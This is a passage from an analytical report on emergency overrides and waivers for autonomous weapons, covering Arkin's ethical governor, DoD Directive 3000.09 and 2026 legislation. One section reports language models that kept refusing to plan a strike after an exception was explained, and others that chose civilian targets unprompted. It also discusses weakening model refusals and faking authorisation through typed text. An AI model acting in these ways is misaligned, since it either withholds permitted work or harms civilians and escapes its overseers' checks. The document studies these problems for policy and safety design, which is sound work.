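| Battleshort | The equipment and its crew | Saving the crew and winning the fight | Usually |
| Hospital block, with a full ward | Patients and medical staff | Saving people in the town | Rarely |

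A senior operator who departs from a reactor's licence is deciding which course will better protect the people around the plant, whereas the commander who fires on the full ward is trading the lives of one group for those of another. The commander has no "adequate or equivalent protection" to look for, because the patients gain nothing from the strike.

Personal danger may encourage a commander to deviate recklessly, whereas it gives a pilot reason not to. If the rockets are also falling on the command post, a wrong decision to fire protects the commander and kills somebody else. Requiring a second person to agree, as two-key authorisation does for some weapons, helps only if that person is not under the same fire.

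US nuclear law contains one exception that could expose people living near a plant to risk for a purpose other than their own safety. Section 50.54(dd), also in eCFR, lets a plant's operator depart from its licence in a "national security emergency" when immediate action is needed to meet national security objectives and no action within the licence that would meet them is immediately apparent.

Only an act of Congress or a presidential order can establish such an emergency; a senior operator cannot declare one. The country's highest military authority must also designate the objectives through the NRC, and the plant must use the override in accordance with the law.

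## What overrides have been designed for weapons that encode the law?

The overrides in plants, aircraft and warships lift limits that engineers or regulators wrote for those systems. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues Alan Wagner, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology instead encoded prohibitions from the law of war in the control software of a simulated armed robot, then designed a way for people to lift them. They did this in a three-year project for the US Army Research Office that ended in 2009.

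### The ethical governor

The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a convoy. A component called the ethical governor sits between this software and the weapon. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits.

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain how the governor works. It turns sensor readings and map data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility", and checks them against two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the ROE, and the shot must not violate any of them. Obligations come from the ROE alone, and at least one must call for the shot. If the shot passes, the governor searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely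 to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the shot fails a test, or every option would do too much harm relative to the target's importance, the governor blocks it and reports the reason.

The governor allows a shot only if an order calls for it, so it also blocks lawful shots that nobody has ordered. When a commander sees that the governor has blocked a shot, the reason may be a gap in the mission's orders rather than a legal problem.

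Each rule is a record with a type, an origin, a plain-language description and a logical form. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, is written as "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", and it blocks the shot whenever the system has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The record also has an active flag, and the governor ignores any rule whose flag is off. Planners can use the flag to turn on particular ROE for one mission, and the flag can also mark a rule that an operator has overridden. Turning off one flag could therefore lift the hospital rule and leave the others in force.

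The software keeps rules from the law of war in a long-term memory that carries over between missions, and the rules of engagement for each mission in a short-term memory. Changing the long-term memory requires "two-key" permission, meaning two authorised people must each approve the change.

The encoded law left out part of the real law. The prototype's hospital rule repeats the Geneva Convention's words that civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack, but it has no clause for a hospital that has lost its protection, so the governor would block firing even in the car park case.

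In one simulation, a drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected bomb releases that would have damaged either building and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. An absolute prohibition protected the hospital, but only a sliding scale protected the apartment building. The acceptable harm to civilians rose with the target's "military necessity", a number from 1 to 5, and at level 5 the prototype accepted even high collateral damage.

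The researchers made up these values for the demonstration, and a sliding scale fits the proportionality rule. But an officer under pressure could raise the number from 3 to 5 and obtain a strike that the governor had blocked, without using the override.

### Lifting a prohibition

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, assign overrides to a second component, the responsibility advisor. Its purpose is to make clear to officers, before and during a mission, which of them will answer for what the robot does. For the launcher in the hospital grounds, the process would run roughly as follows:

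1. The governor blocks the shot. The operator's screen lists each prohibition that the shot would violate, explains why, and shows any relevant expert opinion. The operator can ask to see the law itself.
2. The operator confirms that they understand each violation and ticks off the prohibitions to lift.
3. A second authorised person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, enters a separate code.
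4. The system logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities, including lawyers in the US military and "International Authorities", which the paper does not name.
5. When the operator tries to fire, the system warns of any violations that remain. It also says if no order requires the shot. Only a second pull of the trigger fires the weapon.

Arkin and colleagues regard the robot as no longer autonomous from the moment of the override. They treat it as an extension of the soldier, and the people who gave the command must accept all responsibility for what follows.

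Arkin and colleagues adapted the requirement for two people from an existing safety rule. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) says that firing a weapon should take at least two independent, validated messages in the proper sequence, each resulting from a separate action. One operator could send both messages, and the guide's definition of an authorised sender is broad enough to include a machine. The rule therefore mainly prevents accidents, such as a stray signal or a slip of the hand. Requiring two different senders also makes it a check on one person's judgment, though a weaker one if the superior is the one who wants to fire.

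Arkin and colleagues take their justification for an override from Walzer. In his book they find four ways a force can treat the laws of war when obeying them would have bad consequences. It can ignore them whenever doing so seems to lead to a better outcome, let them erode as its cause seems more urgent, obey them whatever happens, or override them only in the face of "imminent catastrophe". The researchers want the robot always to obey, and would reserve the last option for a human commander or statesman.

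But their procedure does not test for a catastrophe. The operator must acknowledge which rules the shot would break, but does not have to say what danger justifies breaking them. The override also does not expire after a set time. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overriding prohibitions, and say it "may be wise to omit" the override "entirely", so that the system can only err by not firing.

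Walzer's argument also applies to few of the overrides that commanders would probably want. In the quarry case, the commander needs no moral permission to break the law, yet the shot would still be reported to international authorities as a use of potentially illegal force. This could deter commanders from correcting a plain error, and reviewers would receive many cases that raise no legal question. Under a better procedure, the operator would state whether the system has the facts wrong, the rule is incomplete or the law itself prohibits the action, and only overrides of the last kind would go straight to outside authorities. Operators would have an obvious reason to choose the first answer, so somebody would have to check a sample of the overrides.

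Arkin and colleagues do recognise that the rule itself may be at fault. They assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code. A review of an override in the car park case could therefore trace the fault to a programmer who left out the exception.

### What the team built and tested

The team implemented the governor in MissionLab, its own software for specifying and simulating robot missions. One test recreated a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated drone identified the group, and the drone's control software proposed an attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

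The tests show that the software applied its rules correctly to the facts it received, but not that a drone could gather those facts in a real war. The researchers assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately, which they admitted was not yet possible in most situations.

They also built the part of the responsibility advisor that officers would use before a mission. The user logs in with the date of their last training and chooses a mission. The system shows each obligation in plain language, with news reports of related cases, and then any prohibitions that have changed since the training. The user accepts them one at a time and types their name to take responsibility. In a feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the system displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. Experiments were still under way on whether such advice makes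 people obey the law more often.

The override seems to have remained largely a proposal. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists a video of an operator interface for the governor, so the team had at least a demonstration screen. But the report describes no trial in which anyone overrode a prohibition, so nobody knows whether officers would read the warnings under rocket fire or how long the procedure would take.

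The same project surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. Fifty-nine per cent of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the figure may not represent wider opinion.

The team designed another override for a limit that takes effect after a strike goes wrong. The robot keeps a score that rises when a strike kills friendly troops or civilians, or does more damage than the target's importance justifies. The researchers call this score "guilt", although they do not suggest that the robot feels anything. As the score passes successive thresholds, the software turns off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive, until all of them are off.

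In one simulated mission, the software predicted that a guided bomb would cause no civilian harm, but the bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. With weights the researchers chose arbitrarily, the score rose to 57.75 out of a maximum of 100. If the score passes the maximum, the weapons stay off until an after-action review. Arkin and colleagues suggest that operators might be able to override this lockout if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

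The lockout reverses the order of break-glass, because the review normally comes before the robot can fire again. Its formula also contains an automatic exception. The software multiplies each increase by a factor between 0 and 1, which may be lower when military necessity is high, so a robot on an urgent mission can do more unintended damage before it loses its weapons.

The convoy near the hospital is also an example in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a recent paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The paper proposes running many simulated variations of such a mission and scoring how well a weapon complies with IHL and wider ethical standards. It does not discuss overrides. A score earned with every limit in force would be weak evidence of how the weapon behaves after an officer has lifted one.

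### How a stop can turn into permission

In the 2009 design, the governor controls a variable called Permission-To-Fire, and an operator's override reverses whatever the governor has set. Arkin and colleagues list the four possible combinations:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final permission | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire | The system holds its fire |
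| Do not fire | On | Can fire | The operator commands the system to fire despite its prohibitions |
| May fire | Off | Can fire | The system has an obligation to fire |
| May fire | On | Cannot fire | The operator cancels the system's permission |

This is exclusive OR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If *G* is the governor's permission and *O* is the override, the final permission is *G* ⊕ *O*, so the same input serves as both a permissive override and a stop override. Permitting a shot requires two people and a series of warnings as safeguards, but a single operator can stop one immediately.

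The table is safe only if the governor's setting stays the same while the override is on. Suppose the launcher is in a field and the governor permits the shot. The operator sees children nearby, whom the sensors have missed, and overrides to stop it. The launcher then drives into the hospital grounds, and the governor changes to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it now reverses that setting, and the weapon may fire at the hospital. Because the operator asked only for a stop, this could therefore happen without anyone ticking off the hospital rule, a second officer entering a code or a lawyer receiving a notice.

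An override used to stop a shot might end up permitting one even if the launcher doesn't move. The design also lets an operator who stops a shot remove the obligation that called for it. If no obligation remained, the governor would change its own setting to "do not fire", and an override that was still on would turn this into permission to fire.

The opposite error would harm the town. If two officers override a mistaken refusal and the system then corrects its map, the exclusive OR would block the weapon from firing because the governor and the officers' override would both permit it.

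Arkin and colleagues present the table as a set of values at one moment and do not specify what happens when the governor's setting changes. An engineer who implemented the table exactly as written could therefore introduce an error. Cancelling the override at every change would avoid this. The warning before the second trigger pull might also catch the error if a person were firing, but an autonomous weapon can fire without a trigger pull.

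### Separate inputs for stopping and permitting

A safer design would use separate inputs. Let *S* mean that somebody has ordered a stop, *Vₖ* that the shot violates prohibition *k*, and *Pₖ* that two authorised people have given a valid permission to disregard that prohibition. The weapon could then fire only if

¬*S* ∧ (¬*V*₁ ∨ *P*₁) ∧ (¬*V*₂ ∨ *P*₂) ∧ …

In words, nobody has ordered a stop, and for every prohibition, either the shot doesn't violate it or a valid permission covers it. The governor's checks on orders and proportionality would apply as before. The two designs give different results in the example of the moving launcher:

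| Event | Governor's setting | Stop command | With exclusive OR | With separate inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The launcher is in an empty field | May fire | Off | Can fire | Can fire |
| The operator sees children and stops the shot | May fire | On | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| The launcher enters the hospital grounds | Do not fire | On | Can fire | Cannot fire |
| The operator releases the stop | Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |

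Separate permissions also help when a new violation arises after an override. Suppose two officers lift the hospital rule for the launcher in the car park, and surrendering soldiers then walk into the blast area. Under the exclusive OR, the governor was already set to "do not fire", so the new violation doesn't change its setting and the weapon can still fire. With separate inputs, the permission covers only the hospital rule, so the rule protecting soldiers who surrender blocks the shot.

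Each permission should be as narrow and short-lived as a break-glass override, and should end immediately if anyone orders a stop. Lifting the stop shouldn't restore the permission, because whatever worried the operator may also have undermined the reason for granting it.

The Department of Defense's updated safety guide (2021) supports this approach. It says that designers should prevent hazardous mode changes, include an abort function that puts the system in a safe state, and make sure that nothing can subvert an authorised human command. A stop that later allows the weapon to fire would fall short on all three points.

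If a stop command always takes priority, an enemy who could forge one could disarm the weapon while the rockets kept falling. The system should therefore verify that the command comes from an authorised operator, but it should not make that operator wait for anyone's approval.

### A weapon that refuses only the unexpected

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that Arkin's governor attempts too much, because reasoning about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality, is prone to difficulty and may introduce fatal errors. They prefer "minimally-just" AI. People would choose targets in the usual way, and the weapon would have a small set of hard-coded rules for recognising protected symbols, protected places and signs of surrender. For example, a missile heading for a warehouse would abort the strike if it detected a red cross on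 the roof.

Galliott and Scholz describe no command that would make the weapon continue after such a refusal. But their weapon responds only to a protected object that is *unexpected*, and people decide which objects to expect when they plan the targeting, before launch. If targeting staff already know about the hospital and have decided that it has lost its protection, the weapon would presumably continue.

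This would suit the car park case, because staff could examine the warning and the evidence before anyone launched a missile. But the same process could send a missile into the full ward, because the weapon would not refuse the strike if staff had treated the patients' presence as expected. Galliott and Scholz want the weapon to generate a log for later review. It would need to include what staff told the weapon to expect, and why, or the most serious overrides would not appear in it.

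An enemy could also paint a red cross on a launcher to turn the missile away. Galliott and Scholz answer that this would be perfidy, the treacherous misuse of legal protection, and that attackers could ask the Red Cross about suspicious sites. They also discuss markings that only a machine can see, and disguises that hide a real symbol from the machine. In one experiment with altered stop signs, image-recognition software misread every sign as a speed limit. Other researchers found that software that first located the sign and then classified it recognised the same signs every time.

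Galliott and Scholz find this encouraging but call for more research. Road signs are an easy test compared with a battlefield, where smoke or damage may obscure the symbol and an enemy will keep trying new patterns. A false symbol would cause a mistaken refusal while the missile is in flight, leaving a commander very little time to correct it.

### Returning control to people and permission to weapons

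Other work on overrides responds to the worry that people will trust the machine too much. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp argue that states should build command "reentry" pathways into fully autonomous weapons. Their example is a Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent missile attack even though his computers rated the data highly reliable. There were no missiles, and his decision averted a nuclear launch.

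The example is a good argument for stop overrides but a much weaker one for permissive overrides, because the officer's judgment prevented an attack. Jensen and Sharp nevertheless accept that a person might re-enter the loop to make a weapon act. They would hold that person responsible for an unlawful or more harmful result unless the circumstances justified the intervention. They would excuse a justified intervention whatever its outcome, much as the Nuremberg judges assessed Rendulic on what he knew at the time.

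When the machine refuses to fire, a commander who trusts it may let a mistaken refusal stand while rockets hit the town. In the full ward case, the same trust saves the patients.

A weapon may also regain permission without any command, so Oktenli, in the August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, wants weapons to regain permissions more slowly than they lose them. Otherwise, he warns, a weapon can alternate between permission and refusal as its evidence hovers around a threshold, which he calls "permission flapping". The engineering remedy is hysteresis, which sets different thresholds for losing and regaining permission. For example, a weapon might lose permission when its confidence in a target falls below 95 per cent, and regain it only after confidence has stayed above 98 per cent for 30 seconds.

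A defensive system facing a mass attack may need to recover faster than a loitering munition near civilians, so Oktenli does not propose one set of numbers for every weapon. He wants testers to attack the recovery process with jamming and decoys, and to plot the weapon's permissions throughout the attack.

Flapping would be especially dangerous in a weapon with the exclusive-OR override. If an operator had set the override to stop a shot, every drop in the quality of the evidence would switch the governor to "do not fire", which the override would reverse into permission to fire. An enemy who jammed in pulses could therefore give the weapon permission to fire when its evidence about the target was weakest.

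### Why a language model's refusal is harder to lift

The Georgia Tech rules are symbolic, so an engineer can read the hospital rule, see whether it is active and turn it off without changing the rule on surrender. Arkin and colleagues deliberately kept most forms of machine learning out of the ethical parts of their design. They cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who points out that people can always check symbolic facts and rules and correct them if necessary.

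A language model does not store each rule separately. Its refusals depend on many numerical weights that are adjusted during training. Engineers can rewrite the model's instructions, retrain it or alter its internal activity to make it refuse less often. But a change that makes the model discuss strikes near one hospital may also weaken its refusals about other hospitals, or about prisoners. The engineers would have to test for these side effects, which they could not do in the few minutes the commander has.

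Explaining an exception to the model may not be enough either. If an officer explained that the hospital had lost its protection, a model that behaved like those in *Blind Refusal* might discuss the law sensibly but still not plan the strike. Drinkall's models had the opposite fault. They chose civilian targets even though nobody had lifted a limit. In a real system, a log of overrides would not record such a choice.

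An explanation typed into a language model is also easy to fake. The text alone does not show whether two authorised officers approved an exception or one operator falsely claimed that they did, so separate software has to verify the officers' identities.

Keeping the legal limit outside the model would be safer. The model could read reports and suggest targets, while a symbolic component like the governor decided whether the weapon could fire. Two officers could then lift one named rule in that component, and the software could check their codes and end the permission on time. If the model still refused to help with planning, staff would have to do that work without it. But the symbolic component can only apply its rules to the facts it receives. If the model has labelled the hospital as a barracks, the governor will find no violation and will allow the weapon to fire without an override.

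## On what terms can armed forces waive their own rules on autonomous weapons?

The override on Arkin's robot releases a single shot. In an emergency, armed forces may also want to set aside their rules about which autonomous weapons they can build and issue to troops. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain weapons, but lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

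The reviews are the department's own policy, so it is free to relax them. The waiver doesn't release anyone from IHL.

### The two senior reviews

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service interprets this as broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of each shot. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although the service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that a number of news reports have said that it does.

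Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

For a munition that searches for rocket launchers and attacks them without human approval, officials in the first review would have to verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They would also check that the munition breaks off or requests instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. In the second review, they would look at results from tests under realistic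 conditions, the operators' training, the final legal review, and whether engineers could quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaved in unintended ways.

Many weapons are exempt from senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. They also include weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on a staffed base or crewed ship, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people. A gun that shoots down rockets headed for a base would normally be exempt, but a munition that searches for the launcher would not. A force under attack can therefore already use some of the autonomous weapons it most needs without a waiver.

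### What the waiver removes

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, any of three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirements in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that phrase, set a time limit or require anyone to examine the decision afterwards.

The same officials carry out the reviews and may request waivers. An under secretary who expects two colleagues to object could therefore try to bypass them by asking the Deputy Secretary for a waiver, although the Deputy Secretary would presumably ask for their views. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, listed the requesting officials with "and" instead of "or", which may mean that they had to request a waiver together.

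The waiver removes only the duty of senior officials to check that the armed services have met their obligations. The services must still test the weapon and have lawyers review it, and the people who authorise or operate it must still obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. But a service in a hurry might test too little, and no senior official would have to find out before the weapon reached the front.

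The 2012 version of the directive expressly barred waivers of the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that wording. Previously, senior officials had to make sure the legal review was complete even if the Deputy Secretary had waived everything else on their list. The Deputy Secretary can now waive that check too. This may change little in practice, because the directive also requires a legal review elsewhere.

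Suppose that after weeks of rocket fire, the Deputy Secretary waives the reviews for the launcher-hunting munition, and the unit near the town receives it a year early. The waiver doesn't change the commander's legal position. If the launcher stands against the wall of the full ward, IHL still forbids the strike, and if the munition has a block on hospitals, the waiver doesn't switch that block off. But without the reviews, the munition is more likely to carry an inaccurate map or to mistake an ambulance for a launcher. A commander who knows this must allow for it when taking the precautions IHL requires, perhaps by keeping the munition away from the town.

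The directive also leaves open whether a waiver still applies after engineers change the weapon. It requires a new review if changes to the software, targets or operating environment take a weapon outside what the officials approved, but a weapon fielded under a waiver has no approved limits to compare with. The sensible reading is that the waiver covers only the version described in the request.

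### What Congress and the public learn

Until recently, the department could grant a waiver without promptly telling Congress. Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 now requires it to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days. The notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon and state how long the department expects the waiver to last, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) published by the Institute for Law & AI. It must be unclassified, but may have a classified annex.

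Two earlier laws overlap with this one. The 2024 act requires the department to inform the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver. Section 1061 also requires that report to cover legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

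Thirty days is long compared with the one hour a US reactor crew has to report a departure from its licence. The delay hardly matters for a weapon that is only entering development, but it may last through most of the fighting if the weapon goes straight to the front.

A larger weakness is that the department doesn't have to tell Congress when it extends a waiver. It could say in the notice that it expects a waiver to last six months, then let it run for years. Basumallik and colleagues propose an amendment that would require notice of every extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date. Without the amendment, they warn, the yearly reports might also omit waivers from earlier years.

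It is unclear whether the department has ever used the waiver. The Congressional Research Service and Basumallik et al. both explain how it works, but neither cites a case. This is weak evidence that the waiver has never been used, because the notices go to committees and even unclassified notices may not be public.

Little more is known about the reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a defence official declined to comment on individual systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) adds that, as of July, there were no reports of the United States deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the department had not directly denied deploying them. If the United States has deployed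 none, it has probably had little need for waivers.

### Avoiding the review without a waiver

A force can also avoid the review by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous. The classification depends on how the force intends to use the weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, and Just Security concludes that the drones could be autonomous but are reportedly used as semi-autonomous weapons.

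In an emergency, a commander might be tempted to let such a drone choose its own targets, which could take only a new order or a changed setting. The directive forbids this without senior approval, but it is less clear what counts as letting the drone choose. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover, and the question is whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

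Under the directive, a "specific target group" may be a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class such as every tank of a certain model. If the drones can't tell the original tanks from others nearby, they are attacking a class, and the operator has not really selected the targets. A commander under pressure could easily decide that the operator had.

This would have much the same effect as a waiver, with fewer safeguards. The Deputy Secretary must approve a waiver, and Congress must receive a reason for it. The directive calls for a written record when the department decides that a weapon is exempt from senior review, but section 1061 doesn't require the department to send that record to anyone.

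### The waivers proposed in 2026

Several members of Congress tried to put firmer rules into law in 2026, after a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Three of their proposals contain an emergency exception of some kind.

In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced S. 4113, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). It would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision, but let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban for a particular system. In June, Representative Barrett of Michigan offered a shorter text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which covers only offensive force. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, also from June, is the strictest. Her office's summary, *Secure and Accountable Military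 AI Act of 2026* (2026), describes a general ban on autonomous weapons with exceptions for purposes such as missile defence.

The table compares these exceptions with the existing waiver.

| | Directive 3000.09 and section 1061 | Slotkin's bill | Barrett's amendment | Gillibrand's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What gives way | The senior reviews | The requirement of human judgment and supervision, and the duty to follow the directive | The requirement of human judgment in offensive force | Only the 15 days' advance notice to Congress |
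| Trigger | Urgent military need | Extraordinary circumstances affecting national security, and an error rate no higher than that of trained people | An imminent threat to national security | Extraordinary circumstances |
| Authority | Deputy Secretary | Secretary, who may not delegate | Secretary | Secretary |
| Longest duration | No limit | One year | No limit | Notice may come up to 48 hours after first deployment |
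| Renewal | No rule | Up to one year at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals | No rule | Does not arise |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days | 5 days | 5 days | 48 hours after first deployment |

Slotkin's and Barrett's exceptions set stricter procedures than the directive's current waiver but allow more to be waived. The current waiver removes a review but keeps the requirement of human judgment, which the Secretary could suspend under either exception. The exceptions may be broader because the department can rewrite a directive but not a statute, so a statute's drafters have more reason to include a way to suspend its requirements. Neither exception would let the Secretary waive international humanitarian law.

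Slotkin's error-rate condition is the most original part of the proposals. The Secretary would have to certify that the weapon is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained human operators doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. This would prevent a desperate government from fielding a weapon it knows is more error-prone than its own soldiers.

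It would also be difficult to prove quickly that the weapon attacks the wrong target no more often than trained crews do. Suppose crews make that mistake 2 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the weapon's true rate is no higher, testers need about 150 realistic trials without a mistake, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. If the weapon makes one mistake, they need more trials. The bill sets no level of confidence, so an official could certify the weapon on much weaker evidence. The armed forces also may not have good figures for human error under the same conditions.

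Even a sound comparison would leave out the number of attacks and whether they are lawful, both of which matter to the hospital's patients. If crews carry out 50 attacks with a 2 per cent error rate, they can be expected to make one mistake. A swarm with the same error rate that carries out 500 attacks can be expected to make about ten. Lawfulness is left out because the bill measures error against what the commander wanted, so a munition that destroys the full ward as ordered has made no error.

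Barrett's amendment has no such condition. To trigger the waiver, a threat must be imminent but need not be especially grave, although Walzer insisted on both. The Secretary must report how long the waiver will last, but the text would allow it to last until the end of the war.

Gillibrand's exception lets the military notify Congress later than usual, but it isn't really a waiver. An under secretary or the Vice Chairman must still approve the weapon in writing, after realistic testing and a legal review. The bill provides no emergency power for autonomous weapons outside its listed exceptions. The Secretary would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution, which would authorise the weapon for three years. The procedure would be faster than usual, but both houses would still have to vote. That might be acceptable in a long war, but in a crisis lasting a week the weapon would probably arrive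 too late.

Of the seven parts of a break-glass design, all of these exceptions have at least a trigger and a responsible official, though some of the triggers are vague. Only Slotkin's waiver expires by law. Slotkin's and Barrett's bills both require the Secretary to report the safeguards and the intended use, which gives the waiver a rough scope. Slotkin's also requires a new notice if the weapon's targets or environment change substantially. Gillibrand's is the only one of the three bills that makes logging a condition of approval, at least for the uses it classes as high-consequence.

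None of them requires a review afterwards to establish whether the emergency was real or what the weapon hit. The committees that receive a notice may hold a hearing but are not required to, and Congress would normally have to pass a law to end a waiver the Secretary wanted to keep. None of them has a real equivalent of the warning screen either, although Slotkin's certificate comes close because the Secretary has to sign a claim about the weapon's errors.

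### The rewrite of the directive

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June 2026. The draft would instead turn the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. These provisions would supply much of the log that the waiver proposals lack. The draft would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office a large role in checking the weapons, although the department's budget request that year would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

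The committee's draft doesn't mention the waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues think this leaves it unclear whether the waiver would survive. If a statute requires the reviews and contains no exception, a department official presumably can't waive them, which would make the law stricter than the directive, perhaps unintentionally. The milder House draft would give the department a year to update its policy, with procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force. Both were drafts in July, and the final act could differ substantially from either.

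The President has meanwhile ordered the department to rewrite the directive. A national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave it 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the department must then review the directive every year to keep pace with AI. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the order as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. In mid-August, the official list, *DoW Directives*, published under the department's new secondary name, the Department of War, still showed the January 2023 version.

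A new text could narrow the waiver, widen it or make it unnecessary by exempting more weapons from review. The department's recent statements point towards fewer delays. In a strategy memo of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". On that view, avoiding almost any delay could count as an urgent military need. Demand for new weapons is also growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants a new command for autonomous warfare to begin operating by October 2027.

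A treaty, like a statute, could take away the department's power to waive or rewrite some of the rules. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but the forum works by consensus, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the United States does not support a ban. According to Just Security, governments were still discussing a draft text in 2025, and one of the main obstacles was disagreement over how to define an autonomous weapon.

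## What happened when targeting rules had wartime exceptions?

The Pentagon is not publicly known to have used its waiver for autonomous weapons, so the best evidence on how commanders would use an override comes from exceptions to the rules people follow when they choose targets. None of these cases involved a machine that blocked an attack. They are therefore better evidence about who invokes an exception, and how often, than about whether a warning screen or a second officer's code would stop a commander from using an override.

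Most of the exceptions relaxed a policy that was stricter than international humanitarian law but left the law itself unchanged, so a strike that satisfied the relaxed policy could still violate the law.

### Self-defence claims in Syria

During the war against the Islamic State group (ISIS), a secret American unit called Talon Anvil chose most of the targets that US aircraft hit in Syria. In the Fresh Air interview *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, New York Times reporter Dave Philipps describes a unit of about 20 people, mostly from the Army's elite Delta Force, who worked in shifts around the clock and watched video from up to a dozen drones.

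Before a planned strike, the unit had to watch the target to confirm that the enemy was using it and to look for civilians. A commander then decided whether the rules of engagement allowed the strike, sometimes with a lawyer sitting beside them. This could take minutes, or weeks for an important target.

A self-defence exception let the people directing a strike skip these steps and call in an aircraft at once if the enemy was about to kill American troops or their allies. The exception also covered "hostile intent", which US rules define as an imminent threat of attack. By late 2018, Talon Anvil's parent unit, Task Force 9, was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of the airstrikes it called in, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). Its own soldiers were usually well behind the front lines. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported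 that officials said Talon Anvil had used the claim improperly on numerous missions, some against targets far from the fighting.

Wes Bryant, a retired master sergeant who directed airstrikes in the same war, disputes this account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He points out that the self-defence rule expressly covers partner forces and sets no maximum distance. Enemy gun trucks may be miles away and still be closing in on friendly troops. The ordinary approvals can take hours or days, which is too slow for soldiers under attack.

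Bryant is right that a high percentage does not prove abuse. Syrian allies were fighting on the ground almost every day, so many of the claims may have been genuine. But one of his examples of a proper self-defence target is an enemy commander who has organised earlier attacks and is coordinating more. Most of an enemy's officers fit that description most of the time. If all of them count as an imminent threat, the exception covers much of what the slower procedure was meant to control.

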